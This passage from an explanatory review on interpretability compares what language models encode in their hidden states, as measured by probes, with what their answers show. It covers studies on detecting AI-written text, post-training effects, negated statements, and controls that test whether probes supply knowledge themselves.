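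A criterion can also be too high, even in a much larger model. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) reports a pilot test in which Claude Opus 4.6 labeled at most 16% of the AI-written chat messages as AI. Yet its confidence ratings ranked AI messages above human ones with an AUROC of 0.69 to 0.90, depending on the prompt.

### What post-training changes

Laubrock compared six base models of 4 to 12 billion parameters with their post-trained versions. The models judged whether a person or an AI had written German chat messages, newspaper articles and textbook summaries. Laubrock calculated sensitivity from the relative probabilities of the two answers, so the result does not depend on the cut-off at which a model switches from one answer to the other.

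Probes on the hidden states had a median sensitivity of 1.35 on the chat messages and 3.70 on the textbook summaries. The models' answers mostly had sensitivities near zero, and some were clearly negative, such as −1.01 for the post-trained Qwen3-8B on newspaper articles. Adjusting the cut-off would not help a model with negative sensitivity, because the evidence in its answers tends to favor the wrong choice.

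Post-training lowered the sensitivity of the answers by an average of 0.34 (95% confidence interval 0.11 to 0.56). Near chance, a drop of that size lowers AUROC from about 0.60 to 0.50. Unlike the loss of calibration after post-training, this drop makes the ranking worse. Average sensitivity fell in all six model families, but individual results depended heavily on the prompt's wording. Only eight of the 18 combinations of model and text type showed a drop under all three wordings.

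The criterion also changed, at least in how it responded to the stated share of AI-written texts. Some prompts gave this share as 20% and others as 80%. An ideal judge's odds of "AI" would be 16 times higher at 80% than at 20%. The base models' log odds shifted by only 6–51% of the ideal amount, while those of five of the six post-trained models shifted by 1.3 to 3.9 times that amount. Part of this increase came from the post-trained models giving more extreme probabilities in general.

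Post-training can also make answers more sensitive. Laubrock also tested true and false statements containing a negation, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China". Probes separated the true statements from the false ones perfectly in all six base models, but the models' answers did not always separate them as well. Post-training raised the sensitivity of the answers from 0.80 to 3.10 in OLMo 2 and from −0.88 to 4.54 in Apertus 1.5, the highest value the test could measure.

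The difference may arise because the training data of these two models contained thousands of requests to judge statements as true or false, while Laubrock's search found none to judge whether an AI had written a text. To test whether such examples matter, Laubrock trained the OLMo 2 base model on a sample of ordinary training conversations plus about 2,000 correctly labelled news articles. Sensitivity was close to zero without the added articles. With them, it rose to 2.18 on newspaper articles and 1.39 on textbook summaries, but fell to −0.58 on chat messages, where the features that mark news as AI-written instead suggest a human author. The experiment shows that a small number of examples can determine how a model uses information it already has. It doesn't show what caused the original decline, which training on the ordinary conversations alone did not reproduce.

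Laubrock also swapped hidden states between base models and versions from the first stage of post-training. On the textbook summaries, Apertus had a sensitivity of 0.43 before that stage and −0.04 after it. At layer 16 of 32, giving the post-trained model the base model's hidden states for the text made almost no difference, but giving it those for the question after the text restored its sensitivity to 0.41. By the middle of the network, the loss of sensitivity therefore came from how the model used the text when answering. In the lower layers of Apertus, the hidden states for the text also contributed to the loss.

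### The same gap in people

People in the betting and rating experiments may also have predicted better than their stated probabilities show, although this can't explain their low top-1 accuracy. A person who always ranks the true token first still gets a higher perplexity by saying 90% instead of 99%.

Shannon's game uses only the order of a reader's guesses, so it avoids this problem in much the same way as adjusting a model's cut-off does. Laubrock cites another parallel in older psychological experiments, where people who are told the odds usually adjust their judgments too little, as the base models did.

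The gap is harder to study in people, though, because researchers can only compare one kind of answer with another, whereas they can compare a model's answer with its hidden states.

### Does the probe supply the knowledge?

Researchers train a probe on examples labelled with the right answers, so the probe might learn to solve the task itself, using the hidden states only as a detailed description of the text. Its success would then not show that the model had computed the answer.

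*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) offers a widely used check for whether a probe is just memorising. It gives each word an arbitrary label, which a probe can learn only by memorising. If a probe does much better on the real labels, memorisation is unlikely to explain its success. The check is imperfect because accuracy on arbitrary labels depends partly on what the hidden states contain, as well as on the probe's ability to memorise. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that this accuracy dropped substantially when the hidden states came from a model with random weights.

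Memorisation is a smaller concern for the logic questions, because Villuri and colleagues tested the probe on new logical structures. The probe could still have picked up clues in the wording, so they measured how well various clues would work on their own.

| Information available to the predictor | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Shared words in the premises and conclusion | 0.76 |
| A separate text encoder's description of the question | 0.64 |
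| Qwen3-0.6B's hidden states, without the premises | 0.82 |
| Qwen3-0.6B's hidden states, with the premises | 0.96 |

The probe had an AUROC of 0.82 without the premises, so a large part of its success came from invalid conclusions that sounded implausible. But for invalid conclusions that used the same words as the valid ones with the roles exchanged, the AUROC was 0.59 without the premises and 0.92 with them, so the hidden states also contained information about whether the conclusion followed from the premises.

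In another test, the model read an ant's moves on a grid and judged whether a proposed final position was correct. On long paths the probe scored only 0.58, which suggests that the probe could not do the calculation itself when the model had not. On short paths it scored 0.70, compared with 0.59 for the margin.

The margin is a good answer to the objection that the probe supplies the knowledge, because it is measured without a trained probe. On the logic questions, the probe outperformed the margin by 0.08 in the smallest model and by less than 0.01 in the largest, so only that difference could reflect knowledge supplied by the probe.

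The gap may be larger for facts. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) tested three post-trained models on about 1,700 questions, such as which company made a vehicle. The test facts were kept out of the probe's training data, so the probe could not have learned those answers from its labels. It ranked right answers above wrong ones more often than any score based on the models' output probabilities, by a relative margin of 40% on average, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. In 9% of questions, it ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model never gave the listed answer in 1,000 attempts. A bad cut-off can't explain these results, because they compare rankings. However, the probe may have learned general cues about what a right answer looks like.

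Such cues are a serious problem when a model writes freely. Villuri and colleagues had models write their own conclusions and then predicted which were correct. For the 4-billion-parameter model, ten simple features of the visible text, such as its length and whether it was complete, predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.95, compared with 0.82 for the hidden states. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) found that hidden states predicted correctness before an answer appeared, with an AUROC of 0.76. A simple word-based classifier given the same text scored 0.64, but a fine-tuned language model did about as well as the hidden states.

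Laubrock's results also show that a probe may not measure what its name suggests. Simple word counts identified AI-written texts about as well as the probes did. A probe trained on news articles tended to rate human chat messages as more AI-like than AI-written ones, because it had learned what distinguishes AI-written news rather than AI writing in general.

Even a well-controlled probe might combine information that the model never combines. Laubrock's exchanges of hidden states are stronger evidence because they changed the models' answers. Villuri and colleagues did not intervene on hidden states, so the probe's small advantage over the margin could come from information the model had already combined or from information that only the probe combined.
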